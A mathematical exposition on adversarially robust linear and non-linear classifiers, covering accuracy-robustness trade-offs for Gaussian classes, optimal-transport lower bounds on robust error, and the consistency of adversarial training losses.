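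How large the cost is matters more than whether it exists. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that for small ε, the natural error of the ℓ∞ robust optimum exceeds the Bayes error by at most a constant times ε². When the coordinates are independent and every |μᵢ| is at least ε, it also exceeds it by at least a (smaller) constant times ε². For Σ = I and no zero entries in μ, both constants are proportional to

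d − (‖μ‖₁/‖μ‖₂)².

The second term is at most d, and equals d when all the coordinates of μ have the same absolute value. The cost is then zero, which agrees with the exact condition.

A square appears because the Bayes weights already minimize the natural error. Near a minimum, changing the weights by an amount of order ε costs only about ε². The same reasoning applies to the robust error near its own minimum, so what one gains by switching to the robust optimum is also of order ε². For the example with one strong and a hundred weak coordinates:

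| ε (ℓ∞) | Robust error, Bayes weights | Robust error, robust optimum | Reduction | Added natural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0074 | 0.0069 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0202 | 0.0159 | 0.0043 | 0.0011 |
| 0.2 | 0.1015 | 0.0359 | 0.0656 | 0.0204 |

At ε = 0.1, the general bounds put the added natural error between 0.0003 and 0.0032. At ε = 0.05, the adversary triples the error rate of either separator, and the choice between them hardly matters. The trade-off becomes serious only when ε is comparable to the means of coordinates the Bayes classifier depends on.

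### Unequal classes

Let label +1 now have probability π, and bring back the offset b. Write s = √(wᵀΣw), a = (w·μ − ε‖w‖q)/s and t = b/s. The robust error is

π Φ(−a − t) + (1 − π) Φ(−a + t).

For any fixed t, a larger a lowers both terms. So the best direction for w is the one that maximizes a, which is the same as for balanced classes. Minimizing over t then gives t = ln(π/(1 − π))/(2a). With w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) as before, both s and a equal α, and so

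b = ½ ln(π/(1 − π)).

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues state this result for ℓ∞ attacks. The offset b does not depend on ε, but the hyperplane still moves as ε grows because the weights shrink. If label +1 is the rarer one, the hyperplane moves towards the mean of that class and may pass it. So with unequal classes, the natural and robust optima differ for every ε between 0 and ‖μ‖p.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* proves the ℓ2 case for Σ = I. When ε < ‖μ‖₂, the optimal classifier is

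sign( (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) μ·x − ½ ln((1 − π)/π) ),

and its robust error equals the natural error of the Bayes classifier for two classes whose means are closer together, at ±(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)μ. Measured along the line through the means, the threshold is

ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(‖μ‖₂ − ε)).

An adversary thus has the same effect on the threshold as a more lopsided class ratio. (If μ is an eigenvector of Σ and the noise variance along it is λ, the threshold must be multiplied by λ. The paper's appendix prints √λ, which is right only for λ = 1.)

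The paper illustrates the trade-off with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, 20% positives and ε = 0.5. The Bayes threshold is ln(4)/2 = 0.693, and the robust threshold is twice that, 1.386, which lies beyond the mean of the positive class.

| | Bayes threshold | Robust threshold | Always −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0.112 | 0.137 | 0.200 |
| Robust error | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.200 |
| Band mass | 0.155 | 0.094 | 0 |
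| Far error | 0.053 | 0.093 | 0.200 |
| Positives misclassified, no attack | 38% | 65% | 100% |
| Positives misclassified under attack | 58% | 81% | 100% |
| Negatives misclassified under attack | 12% | 3% | 0% |

Under attack, the Bayes classifier has a higher error than a constant classifier. The robust optimum does better than both, but half of its robust error is far error, so the band need not dominate the robust error even for the best separator. Here, the band mass of the optimal separator gives a lower bound of only 0.094 on the optimal robust error, about half the true value.

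The far error consists almost entirely of positives well inside the negative half. Moving the threshold to the right reduces the band mass but increases the far error by misclassifying more positives. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed positive is. If the positives are cases of a disease, for example, a classifier that misses 65% of them on unperturbed data would be a poor choice, whatever its robust error.

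As in the ℓ∞ example, a compromise achieves most of the possible reduction in robust error. A threshold of 1 has natural error 0.118 and robust error 0.192. It achieves three quarters of the reduction, with a quarter of the increase in natural error that the full reduction requires. According to *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, no classifier of any kind improves on the curve that these thresholds trace.

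Random noise can have the same effect on the threshold as the adversary. In this example, adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the inputs makes the Bayes threshold 1.386, the same as the robust threshold. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* also connects noise to the adversary, but it matches the signal-to-noise ratios instead of the thresholds. Its formula gives a noise variance of 3, which would put the threshold at 2.77 unless the inputs were also rescaled.

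The Bayes classifier's natural error is highest when the classes are balanced and falls as one class becomes rarer. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that the robust optimum's natural error can instead rise at first as the classes become unequal. This happens when w·μ > 2α², where w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) is the robust weight vector. For ℓ2 attacks and Σ = I, the condition becomes ε > ‖μ‖₂/2.

When ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and ε rises to 0.75, the robust optimum's natural error is 0.159 with balanced classes, 0.191 when 40% of inputs are positive, 0.229 at 30% and 0.192 at 20%. The Bayes classifier's natural error falls from 0.159 to 0.154 as the positive share drops from 50% to 40%. With an adversary this strong, even a mild imbalance pushes the robust threshold so far that the classifier almost always predicts the common class, so its natural error is close to the rare class's share.

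### A sharper conflict: one strong feature that is sometimes wrong

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), the best-known argument that robustness and accuracy conflict, uses a model that is only partly Gaussian. Each input has one strong feature x₁, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each normal with mean ηy and variance 1. If η is at least 3/√d, averaging the weak features alone gives more than 99% natural accuracy.

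Let an ℓ∞ adversary have ε = 2η. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with natural error at most δ then has robust accuracy at most

δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right on 99% of unperturbed inputs is right on at most 19% under attack.

This happens because the adversary can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy and leave x₁ alone. An attacked input of class y whose x₁ is correct then has the same distribution as an unattacked input of class −y whose x₁ is wrong. A very accurate classifier must label nearly all of these unattacked inputs −y, because its error on unattacked data is at most δ. It therefore mislabels nearly all of the attacked inputs whose x₁ is correct, which make up a share p of the data.

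The Gaussian formula gives a similar collapse for the Bayes weights. In the example with one strong and a hundred weak coordinates, doubling ε to 0.4 reverses the weak coordinates and raises the robust error of the Bayes separator to 0.61. The robust optimum again uses only the strong coordinate, and its robust error is 0.055. Weak coordinates stop being useful to a robust separator at ε = η, but ε must exceed η before they push a classifier that relies on them toward the wrong class.

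The two models differ in how accurate a robust classifier can be. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that uses only x₁ has accuracy p, with or without an attack, for any ε < 1. The model fixes p, so any natural accuracy above p has to come from the fragile features.

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses an all-Gaussian version, in which x₁ is normal with mean y and all features have standard deviation σ. With η = 0.1, d = 300, σ = 1/3 and ε = 0.2, the Bayes weights (1, η, …, η) have a natural error of about one in a billion but classify only 0.05% of inputs correctly under attack. The weights (1, 0, …, 0) have natural accuracy 99.9% and robust accuracy 99.2%. There is still a trade-off, but these weights make only about one extra error per thousand unperturbed inputs. The conflict is severe in the first model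 because x₁ is misleading for 5% of inputs, not simply because there are many weak features.

Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the robustly trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain level of correlation. Standard training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness. Soft-thresholding need not be optimal here, because pixels are neither Gaussian nor independent, but robust training had much the same effect as soft-thresholding.

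## Whether a non-linear classifier could do better

The formula for two Gaussian classes gives the best linear separator. To find out whether a curved boundary could do better, we need a lower bound on the robust error that holds for every classifier.

### Pairing points that cannot both be safe

If two inputs have opposite labels and lie at most 2ε apart, as in the earlier three-point example, no classifier can be robust at both. Bhagoji and colleagues used this fact to derive an exact formula.

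Suppose the classes are equally common, and pair off the mass of class +1 with the mass of class −1. Call a pair a conflict if its two points are at most 2ε apart. Every conflict costs at least one error out of two points. If a share 1 − C of the pairs are conflicts, every classifier therefore has robust error at least (1 − C)/2. The pairing with the most conflicts gives the highest bound, so let C be the smallest possible share of conflict-free pairs. Then

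optimal robust error among all classifiers = (1 − C)/2.

Finding C is a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to match one distribution with another at the lowest average penalty. Here the penalty is 0 for a conflict and 1 for any other pair, and C is the lowest average penalty.

The pairing argument proves only a lower bound on the error. For a finite sample, the Kőnig–Egerváry theorem shows that some classifier attains this bound. In the graph with an edge between every two points in conflict, the largest number of edges with no endpoint in common equals the smallest number of points that together touch every edge. A classifier can accept errors on exactly those points. Among the remaining points, ε-balls of opposite classes do not overlap, so the classifier can label every ball correctly throughout.

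For example, let ε = 0.5, with class −1 at −0.8, 0.8 and 4 and class +1 at 0, 6 and 8. The point at 0 conflicts with the points at −0.8 and 0.8, so three of the six points are in conflict. Both conflicts involve the point at 0, so no pairing contains more than one of them. Hence C = 2/3 and the optimal robust error is 1/6. A threshold at 5 attains this error, misclassifying only the point at 0.

In this example the best classifier is linear, but in general the formula gives only a lower bound for linear separators.

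### What the bound gives on images

In 2019 Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They took 2,000 training images from each of the classes numbered 3 and 7, marked every pair within ℓ2 distance 2ε as a conflict, and found the best matching. They then compared the bound with the error of networks they had trained on attacked images.

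The networks' error under attack was higher than the bound, and the gap widened as ε grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training did not converge for ε above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The bound reached ½ at a much larger radius on CIFAR-10 than on the others, which Bhagoji and colleagues interpret as a sign that its classes are better separated. Image size explains part of the difference in radius, because CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many coordinates.

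For ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, the lower bound on any classifier's error was almost always zero below ε = 0.5. It jumps to ½ at 0.5 because the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. On the same two digits, the logistic regression of Goodfellow and colleagues had 99% error at ε = 0.25, while Bhagoji and colleagues found that robust training of a small convolutional network still worked at radii up to 0.4. A non-linear classifier can therefore do far better than that linear one, but Goodfellow and colleagues had not trained theirs to resist attacks, so the comparison exaggerates how much of the error is due to linearity.

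A bound of zero on a sample does not guarantee zero error on new images. As the sample grows, it includes closer pairs of images from opposite classes, so the bound from a few thousand images tends to be too low for the whole distribution. The classifier that attains the bound may also only memorize a ball around each training image.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the calculation to more than two classes, where randomness can help. Suppose three equally likely images, one from each class, have ε-balls that overlap in pairs but share no common point. Under attack, a deterministic classifier can be right on only one of them. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels in each overlap is right half the time on all three. Randomness gives no such advantage with two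 classes.

On three classes of CIFAR-10, training with TRADES did not reduce a network's error much below 60% at an ℓ2 radius where the optimal error was close to zero. For all ten classes, Dai and colleagues compared their lower bound on error with the best models with provable guarantees. These models had errors of 27% at ε = 1.52 and 44% at ε = 2 on MNIST, and 60% at ε = 1 and 80% at ε = 2 on CIFAR-10. The bound was zero in all four cases. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this work from error rates to other loss functions.

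### Why curves do not help with two Gaussian classes

For two Gaussian classes with means ±μ, the lower bound on the robust error of linear separators came from shifting every input by a fixed vector towards the other class. No classifier has an error below the Bayes error for the shifted classes, so the bound also applies to non-linear classifiers, and the best linear separator attains it. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that when the classes are equally common, a linear classifier is optimal among all classifiers, for every ℓp norm and every invertible covariance Σ.

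In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues considered it unclear whether optimal transport could also handle unequal classes. The shift alone is enough to find the smallest robust error. The Bayes classifier for the shifted classes has the same weights and offset as the best robust separator, and its error on those classes equals that separator's robust error.

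The proof by Dobriban and colleagues covers only ℓ2 attacks and Σ = I, but it establishes something stronger: for any classifier, some linear separator is at least as good in natural and robust error at the same time. It combines two classical results. The first is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let E be any set with probability P(E) under the standard normal distribution, and let E_ε contain every point within ℓ2 distance ε of E. Then

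P(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(E)) + ε),

with equality when E is a halfspace. Of all sets with a given probability, halfspaces grow least when thickened. In the plane, a halfspace of probability 0.5 grows to 0.841 when ε = 1, while a disc of the same probability centred on the origin grows to 0.907.

The second result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, describes the best test for telling two distributions apart. For these two Gaussian classes, it implies that among all regions containing a given share of class +1, a halfspace of the form μ·x ≤ c contains the largest share of class −1.

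Let h be any classifier, with S₊ the region where it predicts +1 and S₋ the rest. Then h makes a robust error on an input of class +1 exactly when the input lies within ε of S₋.

1. Choose c so that the halfspace H₋ = {μ·x ≤ c} contains the same share of class +1 as S₋ does. By the isoperimetric inequality, thickening H₋ takes in no more of class +1 than thickening S₋.
2. In the same way, choose d so that H₊ = {μ·x > d} contains the same share of class −1 as S₊ does. Thickening H₊ takes in no more of class −1 than thickening S₊.
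3. H₋ and H₊ might leave a gap between them, in which case they would not define a classifier. The Neyman–Pearson lemma rules this out. H₋ contains at least as much of class −1 as S₋ does, and H₊ contains exactly as much as S₊. Together S₋ and S₊ cover the whole space, so the shares of class −1 in H₋ and H₊ add up to at least 1. Hence c ≥ d.
4. Place the threshold anywhere from d to c. This can only shrink the two halfspaces, so it cannot raise either class's error.

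Neither c nor d depends on ε, so the same separator matches or beats h in each class at every radius. In the earlier example with ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and ε = 0.5, no neural network can have a robust error below 0.0668.

For one-dimensional inputs, Dobriban and colleagues also conclude that near-optimal classifiers are essentially linear. They consider classifiers whose decision regions are unions of intervals wider than 2ε. For small ε, they show that the robust error exceeds R* by at least a constant times ε times the square of a measure of how far the regions are from half-lines.

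The bound does not fully support that conclusion, because it compares the robust error with R* rather than with the optimal robust error. Even the best linear separator has a robust error that exceeds R* by an amount proportional to ε. A classifier with nearly the same robust error can therefore satisfy the bound while differing from a half-line by an amount that does not shrink with ε. The bound is more restrictive when the classes are far apart, because the best linear separator's robust error is then very close to R*.

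### Measuring concentration with halfspaces

The isoperimetric inequality also suggests a pessimistic explanation of adversarial examples. Under concentration of measure, every set of moderate probability becomes much more probable when expanded to include nearby points. If data have this property, then for any imperfect classifier, most inputs lie close to one it misclassifies. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) tested whether image data have this property in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*.

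They first extended the inequality to Gaussian inputs with any invertible covariance Σ and to ℓp attacks with p ≥ 2:

P(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(E)) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖p).

The matrix norm ‖Σ^(1/2)‖p is the largest factor by which Σ^(1/2) can stretch a vector's ℓp length. When Σ = I, the factor is 1, so the guaranteed growth is the same for ℓ∞ as for ℓ2. For p > 2, a halfspace whose boundary is perpendicular to one coordinate axis attains this growth. This agrees with the earlier result that a single non-zero weight gives the narrowest ℓ∞ band.

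The extended inequality is not enough to carry the proof by Dobriban and colleagues over to ℓ∞, because the slowest-growing halfspaces have normals along the axes rather than along μ, as the Neyman–Pearson halfspaces do. The shift argument avoids this problem.

For real data, Prescott and colleagues searched for a halfspace that contains a required share of the images and grows as little as possible. The distance formula makes the growth easy to compute. As candidate weight vectors, they used the principal components of the data (the directions of greatest variation) with the entries raised to various powers. They chose the best halfspace using half of the images, measured its growth on the other half, and repeated this five times. The table compares their results with those of an earlier method by Mahloujifar and colleagues, which searched over sets built from boxes.

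| Data | Required share | ℓ∞ radius | After thickening, earlier method | After thickening, halfspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal, 784 dimensions | 5% | 1 | 89.8% | 26.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

For the normal data, the true minimum is 25.9%, so the search came very close and the earlier method was far off. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a set with about 5% of the images grows to only 6.3%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration does not explain the weakness of trained networks on these datasets. The inference is sound, since one slow-growing set is enough to show that not every set has to grow quickly.

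The 6.3% is the robust error of an imagined classifier that is wrong inside a halfspace and agrees with the truth everywhere else, not of a linear separator. Prescott and colleagues point out that this classifier may not be learnable. They also use the error-region definition, so the robust error R_ε can be higher by up to the mass in the truth's own band. That mass is probably small here, because 2ε is 0.063, well below the distance of 0.212 that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes.

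### Where curved boundaries win

Outside the Gaussian case, a non-linear classifier can be much more robust. Fawzi and colleagues show this with their images of vertical and horizontal lines, here reduced to 2-by-2 pixels. Let x₁ and x₂ be the left column and x₃ and x₄ the right, each listed from top to bottom. The quadratic score

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

is 1 for both vertical images and −1 for both horizontal ones. It does not depend on overall brightness, because adding a constant to every pixel leaves both differences unchanged. To bring the score to zero, the adversary must make x₁ = x₄ or x₂ = x₃. Each difference is ±1, so the cheapest way is to move two pixels by ½ each, which has ℓ2 length 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

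The brightness separator is at distance 2a from every image, or 0.1 if a = 0.05, and Fawzi and colleagues prove that no linear separator with zero natural error is more robust on average. Considering only separators with zero natural error exaggerates the contrast, since a linear separator that misclassifies one of the four images can be 0.51 from the other three.

| ℓ2 radius ε | Brightness separator | Best linear separator | Quadratic classifier |
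|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The quadratic classifier is nearly as robust as any classifier can be. Images of opposite classes are 1.43 apart, so for ε above 0.714, any vertical image and any horizontal image can be perturbed into the same image. No classifier can then have a robust error below ½.

Fawzi and colleagues also derive general upper limits on the average distance to the boundary. For an accurate linear separator, the limit depends on the distance between the class means, which is only 4a in this example. For an accurate quadratic classifier without linear terms, it depends on the difference between the classes' second moments (the averages of the products xᵢxⱼ), which stays large as a shrinks. A large upper limit allows a robust quadratic classifier but doesn't guarantee one. In the example, the quadratic limit is 2.19, three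 times the true average distance.

They then compared support vector machines on MNIST images of 4s and 5s, with each image scaled to ℓ2 length 1. Kernels allow these machines to have curved boundaries, and a smaller width in the radial kernel allows more intricate ones.

| Classifier | Test error | Average ℓ2 distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| Quadratic kernel | 1.0% | 0.19 |
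| Cubic kernel | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| Radial kernel, width 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 |
| Radial kernel, width 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 |

All the curved classifiers were more accurate, and their boundaries were further from the images. For scale, the nearest image of the other class was 0.72 away on average. The distances for the curved classifiers are upper estimates, because the search for the smallest perturbation may miss a smaller one. A more flexible classifier isn't always more robust, since the radial kernel of width 1 did worse than the quadratic kernel.

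The Bayes classifier has lower robust error than every linear separator whenever its band mass, B_ε(Bayes), is less than the difference between the smallest natural error of any linear separator and the Bayes error R*. This follows because the Bayes classifier's robust error is at most R* + B_ε(Bayes), while a linear separator's robust error is at least its natural error. If linear separators cannot match the Bayes error and the Bayes boundary has probability zero, the condition holds for every small enough ε.

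Suppose inputs are single numbers. With probability 0.3 the label is +1 and the input is standard normal. Otherwise the label is −1 and the input is normal with variance 1 and mean 2 or −2, equally often. The best linear rule always predicts −1 and has error 0.3 at every ε. Predicting +1 only between −0.91 and 0.91 has natural error 0.204. With the best endpoints for each ε, the interval rule has robust error 0.273 at ε = 0.2 and 0.312 at ε = 0.3. It beats the linear rule until ε is about 0.27, while the condition above guarantees an advantage only up to about 0.15.

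Near that radius, the best interval still runs from about −0.9 to 0.9, so switching to the constant rule removes the whole interval at once. Dobriban and colleagues found similar jumps in the optimal classifier for three Gaussian classes.

For small radii, the optimal boundary stays near the Bayes boundary. In *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Morris and Murray (2024) prove that, under regularity conditions, the most robust classifiers converge to the Bayes classifier as the perturbation radius ε tends to zero. Their result allows classifiers with any decision region. They contrast such rich classes with simple ones, for which earlier work had found that accuracy and robustness are incompatible.

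### How large the unavoidable cost can be

An attack usually raises the smallest achievable error above R*, even when every classifier is allowed and the distribution is known. Zhang, Peng and Yang determined in November 2026 how large this increase can be for ℓ2 attacks. They assume that the inputs lie in a unit cube with a density between two positive constants, and they describe the labels with two exponents.

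The first exponent, s, measures the smoothness of η(x), the probability of label +1, along its least smooth coordinate. When s = 1, η changes at a bounded rate, and when s = ½ it can change as fast as the square root of the distance. The second exponent is the κ of the Tsybakov condition, which limits the share of inputs with η within t of ½ to a constant times t^κ. For the worst distribution that meets these conditions, the optimal robust error exceeds R* by an amount of the following order:

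| Case | Order of the cost | Example | Reduction when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κs > 1, or κs = 1 with s ≤ 1 | ε | s = 1, κ = 1 | 100-fold |
| κs = 1 with s > 1 | ε log(1/ε) | s = 2, κ = ½ | about 50-fold |
| κs < 1 | ε^(s(1+κ)/(s+1)) | s = 1, κ = ½ | 32-fold |

The rates follow from counting how often η can cross ½. Suppose that stretches of length h along one coordinate each contain a crossing, and that η stays within about h^s of ½ throughout them. The Tsybakov condition limits their total length to about h^(κs), so there can be about h^(κs−1) of them. Erasing a crossing adds about h^(s+1) to the robust error, while keeping it adds about ε. These amounts are equal at h = ε^(1/(s+1)), and multiplying ε by the number of stretches of that length gives the power in the last row.

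If κs > 1, short stretches are too rare to matter, and a single crossing contributes about ε. If κs = 1 and s > 1, there can be one stretch of each length 1, ½, ¼ and so on. About log(1/ε) of these are long enough to contribute ε each, which explains the logarithm. For s ≤ 1, the condition allows only a limited number of crossings, so the logarithm disappears.

These are worst cases, and the worst distribution can be different for each ε, so they do not show how fast the increase in error from perturbations falls as ε shrinks for one fixed distribution. For a single smooth boundary in a region of bounded density, this increase is at most of order ε.

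A learner with n examples faces a second cost. Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that the smallest worst-case excess over R* is of the order of

n^(−r(1+κ)/(2r+d)) + the cost of attack,

where r is the harmonic mean of the smoothness exponents of all d coordinates. Smoothness in the other coordinates can therefore speed up learning, but it does not change the order of the cost of attack. With d = 1, s = 1 and κ = ½, a million examples make the first term about 0.001, which equals the cost of attack at ε = 0.0001. At larger radii, further data hardly helps. With 784 coordinates of the same smoothness, a million examples reduce the first term by less than 3%, so this theory offers little reassurance about learning a general non-linear classifier from images.

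The method that attains these rates divides the cube into boxes and fits a polynomial to η in each. The boxes must be much wider than the attack radius, with sides of order ε^(1/(s+1)) or more. For s = 1 and ε = 0.0001, that is 0.01, a hundred times ε. The wide boxes smooth away the crossings that would add more robust error if kept than if removed.

The lower bounds apply to linear separators too. A line that does not lie within a hyperplane crosses it at most once, so a linear separator keeps at most one crossing along each line and erases the rest. Its band stays thin, but it incurs the natural error of every crossing it erases, including those a non-linear classifier would do better to keep.

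## Learning a robust separator from data

The formulas for the best robust separator assume a known distribution. A learner has only n labelled examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and can estimate a separator's robust error by the share of examples whose signed margin is at most ε. This share is easy to compute for a given separator but hard to minimize, because it changes in jumps as w and b vary and so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, calls the exact minimization computationally intractable. Learners therefore minimize a loss that varies continuously with the score, hoping that this also lowers the robust error.

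### Adversarial training in closed form

Adversarial training minimizes the average loss after the adversary has attacked every training example. For a neural network, each training step needs a search for damaging perturbations. For a linear separator, the formula for the lowest reachable score replaces the search. If g is a loss that never increases with the score, the objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ g( yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε‖w‖q ).

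*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) minimizes an objective of this form but constrains perturbations to an ellipsoid instead of the ℓp ball.

If g is also convex, as the logistic and hinge losses are, the objective is convex in w and b. This is because the score is linear in w and b, subtracting a norm gives a concave function, and a convex non-increasing function of a concave function is convex. Standard methods can therefore reach the global minimum without computing an attack.

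### A norm inside the loss or outside it

The term ε‖w‖q resembles the penalty on large weights that many learning methods add to their loss. A support vector machine, for instance, can minimize

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖q.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this objective also describes training against a different adversary. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) states the equivalence for an adversary with a budget λ for the whole sample, so the lengths ‖δᵢ‖p must add up to at most λ.

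The hinge loss max(0, 1 − score) rises by at most one unit when the score falls by one unit, so the whole budget can add at most λ‖w‖q. The adversary achieves this by spending everything on one example whose score is already 1 or less. Such an example always exists if no separator classifies the whole sample correctly. (If a separator has all its signed margins above λ, scaling up its weights brings the attacked loss to zero, and the equivalence fails.)

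The following table compares the two adversaries on four examples for a separator with ‖w‖q = 1. The shared budget is 2, four times the individual budget of 0.5.

| Score | Hinge loss | Each example attacked with ε = 0.5 | Shared budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Total | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The shared budget adds 2, as does the penalty λ‖w‖q. The individual budgets add only 1, because the first two examples still have zero loss after the attack. Adversarial training thus penalizes the norm of w only through examples near the hyperplane or on the wrong side of it, and the amount it adds changes as the separator moves.

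For a smooth loss and small ε, a Taylor expansion gives

g(s − ε‖w‖q) ≈ g(s) − ε g′(s)‖w‖q + ½ε² g″(s)‖w‖q²,

where s is the score. This looks like a penalty on the norm and its square, but the coefficients depend on the scores. Tanner and colleagues derive an approximation of this kind and find that it reproduces adversarial training qualitatively, though it is less stable numerically. They also tuned an ordinary squared-norm penalty to give the lowest natural error and found that the result still depended on the radius used in training, so the penalty could not stand in for it.

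Both approaches relate to margin maximization. If some separator classifies the whole training sample correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the separator with the largest minimum ℓ2 margin. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, use the corresponding result for adversarial training, which converges to the w that maximizes

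minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖q subject to ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

For an ℓ2 adversary with ε below the largest achievable margin, adversarial training converges to the same separator as ordinary training, because the term subtracted from the margin, ε‖w‖₂, equals ε for every unit vector w. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the subtracted term is ε‖w‖₁, which favours sparse weights, so the two training methods generally produce different separators.

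### Why a convex loss can miss the best separator

If an input is equally likely to have either label, its robust error is 1 inside the band around the hyperplane and ½ outside it, so a robust separator should keep its hyperplane away from the input, on either side. Minimizing a convex loss g at that input instead favors placing the hyperplane through it. The expected loss at score s is ½g(s) + ½g(−s), which by convexity is at least g(0), so it is minimized at a score of zero, where the input lies on the hyperplane.

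Suppose that the inputs are numbers and ε = 0.5. With probability 0.3 the input is −3 and the label −1, and with probability 0.3 the input is 3 and the label +1. Otherwise the input is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, and its label is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Reversing the signs of both input and label leaves this distribution unchanged, so adversarial logistic regression puts its threshold at 0. All the uncertain inputs are then within ε of the threshold, and the robust error is 0.4. A threshold at 1 has the same natural error, 0.2, but no inputs lie within ε of it, so its robust error is also 0.2. Minimizing the convex loss therefore gives twice the optimal robust error, even with unlimited data.

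A loss is consistent if driving it to its minimum always drives the robust error to its minimum. Frank recounts that no convex loss is consistent for every distribution when all classifiers are allowed, and proves when one is consistent for a particular distribution. If the inputs have a density, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique, apart from changes that don't affect the error. In the example above, uniqueness fails because thresholds at 1 and −1 are both optimal, while the threshold halfway between them is worse. For two equally common one-dimensional Gaussian classes with the same variance, uniqueness holds exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means.

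A linear learner can fail even when the most robust classifier is unique among all classifiers. If 51% of the uncertain inputs have label +1, the most robust classifier labels all of them +1 and is essentially unique. A flexible classifier could give them a constant positive score, but a linear classifier's score must rise steadily from −3 to 3. Adversarial logistic regression moves the linear classifier's threshold only to about −0.04, and the robust error stays at 0.4, while the optimum is 0.196. Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, cites a 2020 theorem by Bao, Scott and Sugiyama that rules out a consistent convex loss over linear models in general. The classical guarantees for convex losses apply to minimization over all classifiers, and even without an adversary, a linear learner that minimizes such a loss can fail to reach the lowest natural error.

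There are two useful cases in which a convex loss does work for linear separators. In one, some separator has robust error zero. Every example with M ≤ ε has an attacked loss of at least g(0), so

R_ε ≤ (average attacked loss) / g(0).

Suppose the loss tends to zero at high scores. If a separator has M > ε with probability one, multiplying its weights and offset by larger and larger constants drives its attacked loss to zero, so any sequence of separators that minimizes this loss has robust error tending to zero. Dohmatob notes this exception for separable data.

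The other case is two Gaussian classes with a common covariance and logistic loss. Let z be the adversary's best shift from the earlier solution, and assume that ‖μ‖p > ε. Shifting every input by z towards the other class is one permitted attack, so for any w and b the worst-case loss is at least the ordinary logistic loss on the shifted classes. The ordinary loss is lowest when the score equals the log-odds of the label, so w = 2Σ⁻¹(μ − z) and b = ln(π/(1 − π)). For these weights z is also the worst perturbation, so the two losses are equal and the weights minimize the worst-case loss too. The weights and offset are twice the optimal robust ones, so they define the same separator. With unlimited data, adversarial logistic regression therefore finds the best robust separator for every ℓp norm and every class ratio. This agrees with Frank's condition in one dimension.

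### A smoothed step in place of a convex loss

Dohmatob instead uses a non-convex loss. The method scales w so that ‖w‖q = 1, then minimizes the average of Q((M − ε)/h), where Q falls smoothly from 1 to 0. With the Gaussian choice Q(t) = 1 − Φ(t), the loss is nearly 1 when M is well below ε and nearly 0 when M is well above it. As the bandwidth h shrinks, the loss approaches the step function that defines the robust error, so an uncertain input has an average loss of about ½ outside the band and about 1 well inside it.

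The theorem covers separators without an offset and adversaries with any norm. If h shrinks suitably as n grows, the separator that minimizes the smoothed loss has a robust error exceeding that of the best such separator by an amount of order

√(d log n / n).

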